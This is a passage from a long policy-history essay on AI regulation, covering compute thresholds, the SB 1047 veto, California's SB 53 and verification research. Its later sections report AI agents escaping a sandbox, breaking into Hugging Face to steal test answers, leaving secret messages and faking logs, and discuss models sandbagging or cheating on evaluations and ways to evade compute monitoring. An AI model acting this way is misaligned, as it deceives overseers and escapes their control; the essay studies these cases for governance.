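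Hooker's index would need some scores for every model, but these could come from cheap benchmarks, with expensive tests only for the models at the top. The argument about startups is sound against a rule requiring expensive tests for every model, which she had not proposed. Like other capability tests, the index would come late and could be gamed, and its percentage cutoff is arbitrary. If developers released 1,000 models in a year, officials would examine 50 to 100 of them, and releasing many trivial models would raise that number without improving safety.

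The defense deals well with harmless models that the filter flags, since their developers only pay for some unnecessary tests, but not with dangerous models that it misses and that never get the closer tests. Hooker was mainly worried about these missed models. Heim and Koessler answered that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would probably be gradual, and that improvements after training were unlikely to let a model catch up with one that had used orders of magnitude more compute. Two years later, some of Anthropic's record-setting models were below the 10²⁶ threshold. Hooker's warning about missed models had proved correct, although these came from a leading company rather than the small developers the threshold was meant to spare.

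### Counting more kinds of compute

The newsletter Transformer had anticipated part of this problem just after OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from reasoning at length before answering. Transformer suggested that regulators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for inference (running the finished model). Alternatively, a law could cover any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 had done. Transformer admitted that this was "a bit of a fudge".

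Developers can easily count the compute used for reinforcement learning, since they know how many operations it took. Counting it helps if this stage uses a large share of the total, but not if a little extra training produces a large gain. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the first stage of training, partly because later stages usually added about 1% to the compute and, in the largest language-model case they knew of, about 14%. If a developer spends 4 × 10²⁵ operations on the first stage and 14% more on later ones, the total is about 4.6 × 10²⁵, less than half the Californian threshold. That total would stay below the threshold even if the later work were worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, making the model perform like one trained with 2 to 8 × 10²⁶ operations.

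Inference compute is harder to count. A single answer takes far less compute than training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the total for a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A threshold based on that total would mostly measure popularity. Regulators could instead limit the compute per answer, but users can often choose how long a model works on a problem. The developer cannot know those choices before training, so the rule would lose one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

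A clause about similar abilities addresses the central problem directly, because it would cover an efficient model whatever its training cost. But someone has to test a model to know whether the clause applies, and the filter was meant to avoid those tests. A few inexpensive benchmarks might be enough for an initial check. The final version of SB 1047 had no such clause, so it would not have covered efficient models that some earlier versions could have.

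### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that a state law might be justified. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules to be based on evidence about how AI was developing and to be able to keep pace with it.

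The first objection resembles Hooker's, though Newsom did not cite her. It is an odd reason to reject the bill outright, because a law that also covered small models would have burdened the startups that opponents wanted to protect. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener complaining that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. Newsom also praised the American AI Safety Institute as a model of evidence-based work, but the bill told developers to consider that institute's guidance and required the state's audit rules to be consistent with it.

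### Expert disagreement and politics

The legislature passed the bill easily despite the split among researchers. The state Senate first approved it 32 to 1 in May. Opposition grew over a summer of public argument, but the Assembly still passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia article on the bill, formally named the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the outcome depended on the governor.

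The bill's opponents focused on Governor Newsom. Eight members of Congress urged him to reject it, as Fortune (2024) reported in August, and the National Venture Capital Association sent his office its *Request for Veto* (2024) on September 12. Pelosi also opposed the bill. OpenAI suggested that companies would leave California and argued that Congress should regulate AI instead. Wiener said that OpenAI's letter did not criticize a single provision, according to a copy of his press release on Longterm Wiki. Better measurements would not have settled whether California or Congress should regulate AI.

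Researchers still influenced these politicians. Members of Congress could cite Li as an expert because of her essay, and Lofgren could argue that safety testing was immature, a point many alignment researchers would have accepted. If the leading scientists had all supported the bill, Newsom would have found it harder to present a veto as a defense of science.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same 10²⁶ figure but relied mainly on disclosure. This is the strongest evidence that the threshold itself did not decide the veto. He evidently could accept a law that covered only the largest models if it demanded less of their developers, which suggests that the burden of SB 1047, and the opposition it aroused among companies and national Democrats, weighed more with him than Hooker's objection did. But his private reasons are unknown, and experts may have changed his mind between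 the two bills. On the day of the veto he announced a group to advise the state on AI, with Li among its members, and its work preceded SB 53.

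## 2022 to 2026: Building people and institutions between the two

Zoe Lofgren's objection that SB 1047 relied on tests nobody had standardized was one case of a wider problem. In June 2024, while the bill was before the California Assembly, Reuel and colleagues published their comparison of American, European and Chinese rules with the tools available to enforce them, and called for more research on those tools and more technical people inside government. By then, fellowships were already placing technologists in Washington, and the governments that met at Bletchley had asked for a joint scientific report on AI.

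### Rules that assume missing tools

There were also gaps in areas other than verifying training runs and testing for dangerous capabilities. Under the EU AI Act, data sets for high-risk systems should have "appropriate statistical properties" and developers should pay attention to bias, but researchers do not agree on how to define or measure fairness. Under Biden's order, the government asked companies how they protected their models' weights. Researchers had ideas for tracing a leaked model to its source or making it destroy itself, but none was ready for use. The order also promoted ways to detect AI-generated content, but detectors were still unreliable on content without a watermark. In China, recommendation services must "actively transmit positive energy", but no training method makes a model follow a chosen set of values every time.

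More research could produce a better detector, but a regulator cannot learn from it which groups a system must treat equally or which messages are positive. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that governing AI involves decisions about values, and they reject the idea that technology alone can prevent AI's harms. When a legislature requires fairness but leaves engineers to define it, the engineers have to make a political decision.

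### A map of the open problems

Later in 2024 Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and 31 others turned the argument into a research agenda, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They sorted the problems on a grid. One side lists capacities, the things a regulator or an outside expert needs to be able to do. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, summarize the six capacities:

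- assessment: evaluating a system's properties, its risks and its effects on society
- access: interacting with a system and getting data about it without unreasonable intrusion on privacy
- verification: checking what a developer claims about a system
- security: protecting a system's parts from theft and tampering
- operationalization: turning governance methods into the daily practice of institutions
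- ecosystem monitoring: following how AI development and use are changing.

The other side lists what these capacities apply to: data, compute, models and deployment. For example, an auditor who wants to probe a company's model needs access to models, and an official who doubts that a company removed private records from its training data needs verification of data. With the grid, an engineer can see which rules a piece of research might serve, and a legislator can check whether anyone knows how to enforce a proposed duty.

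### One cell: verifying compute

Suppose several countries agree to restrict training large models but allow data centers to run finished ones. An inspector would have to establish that a data center's chips were answering users' questions and not training a new model. The operator would not want the inspector to see its users' data or copy its model. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues listed distinguishing training from ordinary use as an open research topic.

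Two years later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had filled in part of this cell. MIRI has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training, and its *Summary* (2026) describes three methods that could support one another.

Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a program that recognizes training from a chip's outward behavior, such as its memory use and power consumption, so an inspector would not have to read anything stored on the chip. They also described how to build programs that detect training runs disguised as something else.

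Naci Cankaya and four colleagues proposed a device that taps every wire carrying information into or out of a data center. The device would remove hidden messages from the data, compute a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes), and send a copy of the hash off-site. The auditors would never see the data, but they could later ask the operator to send the same inputs again and check that the hashes matched. Every party would know how the device worked, so none would have to trust equipment that only a rival understood.

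The auditors could also rerun some of the declared work on their own machines and compare the answers, but rounding complicates the comparison. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each result. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore give slightly different answers.

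An auditor who accepts near matches lets the operator smuggle information out by choosing among the acceptable answers. A choice between two versions of each token would carry one bit, so a million tokens could carry 125 kilobytes. Cankaya showed that most of the apparent randomness in a model's outputs comes from how a developer arranges its hardware and software. An auditor who knows the arrangement can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya's paper won a best-paper award at a 2026 workshop on technical AI governance.

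All three methods apply to data centers that inspectors already know about. In a separate paper, Rahman simulated training spread across many small clusters, each too small to trigger monitoring. A developer could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP this way with less than $4 billion of hardware. By the 2024 estimates, renting chips for an ordinary run of that size would have cost about $70 million. Hiding a run is therefore very expensive, but a determined government could afford it. MIRI concludes that regulators would also need to track chips, limit unregistered hardware and encourage whistleblowers.

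An agreement might also restrict research on better algorithms, which is easier to conceal because it needs far less equipment. MIRI's Aaron Scher examined more than 20 ways to check compliance with such a limit, including international search warrants and automated reviews of training code. Scher identified whistleblower protection as the easiest because it requires no new technology. Legislators could therefore enact it without waiting for researchers.

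### Growth and blind spots

The field got its own workshop in July 2025, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025) lists eight organizers, including Reuel and Lisa Soder, who had jointly led the position paper. Soder worked at interface, a European think tank. According to interface's *technical infrastructure for ai oversight*, regulators and companies often lacked the means to carry out existing policies, and the session would bring researchers together with people from governance institutions. The social event afterward drew 225 people, according to TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025). It was open to anyone interested, so the number is only a rough guide to the size of the field.

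The organizers of the 2026 conference, in Seoul, accepted a workshop on technical AI governance again. They received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44 (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*). Machine-learning researchers evidently saw the topic as part of their discipline. Even so, Soder and Wei wrote in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that the field still lacked "a consistent, dedicated venue". The workshop has to be selected again each year, which makes it a weak base for the field, especially for young researchers who need somewhere to publish.

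A similar conference in Washington grew from more than 150 people in 2025 to more than 200 in March 2026. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, organized it with RAND and two other policy organizations. According to FAR.AI's account, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), many sessions returned to the problem that evaluations, standards and safety frameworks were not keeping up with what policymakers asked of them.

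Some important uses of AI have attracted very little of this work. Charles Pozniak and Jeba Sania of Harvard looked for research on evaluating AI in foreign policy, where officials might use a model to draft a treaty clause or judge whether a rival is preparing for war. They screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 relevant papers. Five concerned real statecraft, such as the risk that models would escalate a conflict in a war game. The other seven used substitutes such as the board game *Diplomacy*. Most of the 12 assessed how models behaved, and there was little on access, verification or security.

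Most machine-learning papers are not about any particular use, so a count of 12 would look small for many subjects. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the records their search had set aside and found no missed papers. If those 500 were a random sample, the share of missed papers could be as high as about 0.6%, or roughly 470 papers among the records they did not examine closely. They also acknowledge that governments may run classified evaluations that no public search can find.

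Their explanation of the gap is more convincing than the count. A cyber evaluator can see whether a model found the hidden file, but diplomats often cannot agree on whether a negotiation succeeded. Governments conceal their aims, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy, and an agreement that looks good at first may collapse a year later. The best data would come from real negotiations, but states are least willing to release it.

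Pozniak and Sania therefore suggest dividing the work into smaller tasks. An evaluator could test whether a model cites its sources correctly when it tracks compliance with an agreement, or whether it preserves the doubts in an intelligence report. The evaluator would compare the model with officials working alone and officials using it, and a person would stay responsible for each decision. Researchers cannot design such tests without learning how a foreign ministry works, so in this case they need the government's knowledge as much as the government needs theirs.

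### Technical people in government

An agency gets little use from a finished tool that nobody there understands. Reuel and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 crashes. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of the flight software involved, so the agency classed it as low-risk and examined it less closely. Limited resources and pressure from industry also contributed. The agency had plenty of engineers, which suggests that a regulator needs people who understand the particular system under review.

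AI agencies have had trouble hiring such people. According to 2017 figures that Reuel and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65% joined private companies and more than 25% stayed in academia. These figures predate the AI safety institutes, so they don't measure how well the institutes have recruited. Government pays much less than industry, and academics who spend time on policy may take longer to get tenure.

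Regulators can pass some of the work to outside auditors and standards bodies, which can pay more. But few organizations could audit advanced AI systems in 2024, and standards bodies rely heavily on experts from the industry they write standards for. That reliance matters much more when a standard determines how much a company must spend on safety than when it helps devices work together, which companies already want.

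Fellowships offer another route. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, also places them in federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows gain experience of government, and their hosts get expert help without having to pay a full salary.

That arrangement led to a dispute over funding in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Critics feared that its money would draw Congress toward catastrophic risk and away from harms that AI was already causing. A funder can shape the advice an office receives by choosing which programs to support, even if every fellow is honest.

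Defenders of the fellowships can answer that a member of Congress hears from many people and still decides how to vote, and that without fellows, an office with no technical staff would depend even more on company lobbyists. Both points are reasonable, but measuring how much influence the fellows had would require comparing offices that hosted them with similar offices that did not. In the meantime, disclosure and a wider mix of funders would reduce the concern.

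Advocates of this route also tried to persuade more technical people to take it. One forum writer told alignment researchers that most policy jobs did not require a political background or unusual social skills. The writer had heard of an influential policymaker who did not know that people can fine-tune a model for a small fraction of the cost of training it. After learning this, the policymaker reportedly came to favor restricting the open release of some models. The story is second-hand, but it describes a gap in knowledge that a technical adviser could fill in one conversation.

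Some of the people who built the research field have since gone to work for a regulator. At least two of the eight organizers of the 2025 workshop have worked at the EU AI Office. EurIPS's *Beyond Regulation* (2025), a workshop program from that December, lists Carlos Mougan as working there, and Soder had joined by July 2026. Both arrived knowing which of the office's legal duties lacked a tool.

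### Two joint reports

Most officials will never work alongside a fellow or a workshop organizer, so they learn about the science mainly from written summaries. More than 30 writers produced the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. Specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to the government-nominated panel, to a group of senior scientists, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They used the comments they considered appropriate.

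Governments and companies could therefore object to a passage but not remove it. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report can include a finding that a government dislikes, but no government has committed to accepting its findings. The published list of panel members' sponsors includes China, India and the EU but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

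Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they warn that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual writer, panel member or supporting government. The most disputed question is the future pace of progress, which they say might slow down, continue at the recent rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. For this edition they added scenarios and forecasts based on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

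The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the new one concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It argues that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a United Nations panel can cover other concerns. An official who reads only this report will still learn less about the harms that critics of the fellowships wanted Congress to consider.

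A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. When abilities change this much between editions, officials have to look elsewhere for current figures.

In the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out which technical problems researchers should work on next. They started from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending a conference in Singapore that May, and revised it after several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei and staff from the British, Japanese and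 Korean institutes.

They aimed to record points of broad agreement, so the result is useful to a funder who wants to know what Chinese and American researchers both consider urgent. But a proposal that divided the participants might disappear from the text or survive only in vaguer form, and a reader could not tell which had happened. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, which can describe two competing views, a consensus document needs wording that both camps will accept.

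Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call their work "not a policy document" and leave policy research out of scope, but in 2026 they added a note that sorts the research priorities into seven areas that officials would recognize, such as cyber misuse, mental health and child safety. For AI-generated sexual abuse images, the note describes the science as comparatively mature and says that the main obstacles are standardization, adoption and safeguards that users can easily strip out. A government mandate could bring progress there. For loss of control, researchers still need evaluations that work when a model can tell that someone is testing it, and a mandate alone would not produce them.

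The same writers state that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". This is close to a policy recommendation. It also implies a limit to their own project, because a research agenda cannot make companies use the safeguards they already have.

Both documents have readers in government. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the International AI Safety Report, and Soder contributed to the Singapore Consensus while at the EU AI Office. The Carnegie study of SB 53 takes up the report's "evidence dilemma", but one person helped write both and may have brought the idea to the study. These are signs of contact between researchers and officials, but none shows that either document led a government to change a rule.

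## 2025: Laws written under uncertain evidence

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that AI rules should rest on evidence. He did not say how much evidence would be enough or who should collect it. Researchers argued about both questions over the following year, and some of them helped shape SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

### How much evidence a rule needs

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policymakers should hold the evidence of a risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" measures against it. A strict law is expensive to obey and hard to repeal, so legislators who misjudge a danger can do lasting damage. The essay called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. OpenAI's biological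 study had tried to measure this by comparing people who used GPT-4 with people who had only the internet.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get, mainly because companies hold much of the data and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers could not learn from it. If a government will act only on published evidence, companies can delay regulation by publishing little.

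Casper and colleagues also argued that the existing evidence leaves out some kinds of harm. Researchers can count a model's openly hostile statements about a group more easily than they can measure subtler bias. A disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research.

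They added that five of the essay's 17 authors had undisclosed company ties, including Fei-Fei Li and Ion Stoica, who had both opposed SB 1047. Readers should have known about these ties, but they do not refute the argument. The essay had also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, so the two groups wanted much of the same information and differed mainly over whether the law should force companies to provide it.

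Casper and colleagues proposed that governments start with rules that produce evidence. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argued that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt reporting rules quickly.

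They listed 15 such measures, including registration of large models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, whistleblower protections, and incident reports. By their count, the European Union had adopted nine in full by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a national AI institute.

Mandatory records would also weaken companies' incentive to avoid writing about dangers in their products. Lawyers often advise companies not to, because an opponent can use the documents in court, but a company gains less by staying silent if every developer must keep such records. Courts could also compare one developer's precautions with another's, though none of the seven jurisdictions in the survey had a rule for this.

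The same reasoning makes a crude compute threshold easier to defend. A threshold that triggers a ban needs more careful justification than one that triggers registration, because a company that has to register a harmless model loses only some time on paperwork. Hooker's worry about dangerous models below the threshold remains, since their developers would report nothing.

Companies might object that the 15 measures are burdensome and could lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answered that the largest developers had already promised to do the most demanding ones, and that stricter laws would follow only if the new evidence persuaded legislators. The first answer is less convincing for small developers that have made no such promises.

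### From an expert report to a law

The advisory group that Newsom had announced with his veto was led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization. On June 17, 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended "trust but verify", the mix of company disclosure and government checks that SB 53 later drew on.

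Bommasani had therefore helped write both the essay on the need for strong evidence and the plan for producing it. He and his co-authors returned to the subject in *Science* that year, joined by Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites the article. Anka Reuel, who had mapped the tools that regulators lacked, also helped write the California report. Casper and his co-authors had thanked Bommasani for discussions. These researchers were clearly in contact, though it is hard to tell who persuaded whom.

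The report did not endorse a bill. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 with provisions based on the report's recommendations, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after his veto.

### What SB 53 requires

The law has two tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company with such a model and more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Most duties apply only when both tests are met, so a startup with $400 million in revenue would be exempt from most of them, however capable its model.

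California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of their models. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report certain risks.

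According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, though they do not have to follow any particular standard. The state also does not specify how safe a model has to be. But once a company publishes its framework, the state can penalize the company for breaking its commitments.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold. The committee's September 2025 analysis says they did this to address opponents' concerns, while *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Earlier drafts would also have let the attorney general update the law's definitions. In the final version, according to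 the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Department of Technology recommends changes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The loss of the audits looks like a political decision. A shortage of qualified auditors could have justified a delay, but the bill had already allowed more than four years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state now had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

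### New York and Illinois follow

New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025. Its definitions, duties and penalties originally differed from those in California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 removed most of the differences, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois then passed SB 315, which closely follows the other two laws but adds mandatory outside audits from 2028. California had dropped a similar requirement. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones.

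The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Similar laws also make compliance simpler for a company that operates in all three states. But any mistake in the shared text applies in all three, including any in the definition of a critical safety incident, which the states copied word for word.

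### The first year of SB 53

The first public dispute came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and said that the wording of its own safety framework was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026). SB 53 makes this kind of dispute likely because companies write the promises that the state has to enforce, and a vague framework is safer for a company than a precise one.

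That summer, OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models, running as agents, were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. They found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

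Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law might not cover this. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that the model use deception against its developer to escape control or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and that the event show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They think the breach might meet the first two conditions, but that the third would be the hardest to meet.

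On August 10 a state official told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked some of their activity logs. This is strong evidence of deception, but the public learned of it only after the hearing. The investigators had access only because OpenAI allowed it.

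A lower compute threshold alone would not have made the breach reportable, because the breach also had to meet the definition of an incident. That definition has the fault Casper and his colleagues had warned about, because it requires proof of serious danger before a company has to supply the information that might prove it.

Arnold and Llerena would have companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or expose security failures, even if nobody is hurt. They would also let an agency adjust the list. A broader rule might overwhelm a small state office with minor reports, so they suggest periodic reports for most events and quick notice only for the most serious. The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower rule, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an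 AI company reportable".

It is also uncertain whether companies are obeying the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Only a developer knows exactly how much compute it used, so the state depends on each company to recognize that the law applies to it.

In their November 2026 study, Ziosi and colleagues still called SB 53 a critical first step. They noted that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier, such as models breaking into outside databases, had now been documented. They wanted California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

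The laws also left officials with technical questions. One is how detailed a framework should be, which the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had made urgent. A court can judge whether a developer kept a promise to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated score on a named test, but it will struggle to do so if the promise was to act when risks become "significant". Another is how to sort incident reports, since staff in the emergency office have to tell a familiar software fault from the first sign of a new ability.

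By then OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The first two resemble parts of the bill he had vetoed. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer California laws on AI auditing. One creates government-approved auditors and the other will require auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire one.

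### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Commission then organized a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to work out the details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups could comment. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Bommasani, Reuel and Marta Ziosi were vice-chairs of other groups, so several people worked on both the European and the Californian approach.

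The code requires more than SB 53. A developer must bring in independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers less reason to help end that shortage.

The drafters weakened some provisions. Early drafts required every developer to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, only listed it among the risks that developers should consider. The drafters had to decide which harms deserve a legal duty, and better tests would not have settled that question.

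The final code appeared in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

Incident reporting has been difficult in Europe too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes legal uncertainty about what developers must report. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software library RubyGems. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

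### How many models the thresholds will cover

The AI Office also needs to know how many models it will have to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number by estimating how much compute the world will use for AI and dividing that compute among models of different sizes.

They had two estimates of how fast the total was growing, 3.4 times a year and 6.3 times a year. They trusted the first more and gave it three times the weight, which produced a growth rate of about 4.1:

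(3 × 3.4 + 1 × 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

Next they assumed developers would use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide the training compute among models, they used Epoch AI's records for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of that year's training compute. Their program drew random models in each size range until it had used up the compute for that range, then counted the models above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

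| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. This is limited support because they had built the method using data from the same years. Their estimate for 2024 is a somewhat better test, although they took the size of that year's largest AI model from recorded data. They estimated 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24.

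The forecast only approximates the number of models the AI Act will cover. It includes some that companies release only outside Europe and some that came out before the duties began, but leaves out models that other companies modify, which the Act may also cover. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, so the true totals could be higher.

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 covered models a year, a number a regulator could plan its staffing around. The moving threshold might also cover an efficient model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. But the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, even if smaller models were becoming more dangerous.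 The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

### Tests that models can recognize

A threshold only selects models for closer examination. In 2025, the results of that examination became harder to trust because, as the second International AI Safety Report found, models could more often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave with a customer. A model might also do badly on purpose in a test for a dangerous ability. Under many safety frameworks, a high score triggers extra safeguards, so a deliberately low score could leave them switched off. Tests of safeguards are less affected, because if a tester gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the safeguard has failed whether or not the model recognized the test.

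Models also cheat on tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. SB 53's incident rule excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out. The exclusion sensibly lets testers provoke bad behavior without filing a report each time, but it is hard to apply when a model leaves the test and attacks a real company, as OpenAI's agents did.

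More contact between researchers and legislators would have helped with the wording of that rule, but nobody yet knew how to build a test that models could not recognize.

### The institutes turn toward security

The government bodies best placed to work on such tests were also changing. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Casper and colleagues, writing that month, did not know whether the American institute would survive the change of president. It survived, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

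CAISI was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also had to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, which could conflict with its testing work because the results might support such regulation. Its testing remained voluntary. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner praised this arrangement as an "early alert system" that avoids confrontation with the industry.

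Cyber and biological tests were among the best developed, and politicians who disliked talk of AI safety could still support the new focus as national security work. But the change was a political choice, made without any new finding that other risks had become less serious. It also matters to the states. California's SB 53 requires companies' frameworks to show how they follow national and international standards, according to Brookings. The state still depends largely on federal and international bodies to write those standards.

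## 2023 to 2026: The dispute over priorities and the evidence of separate circles

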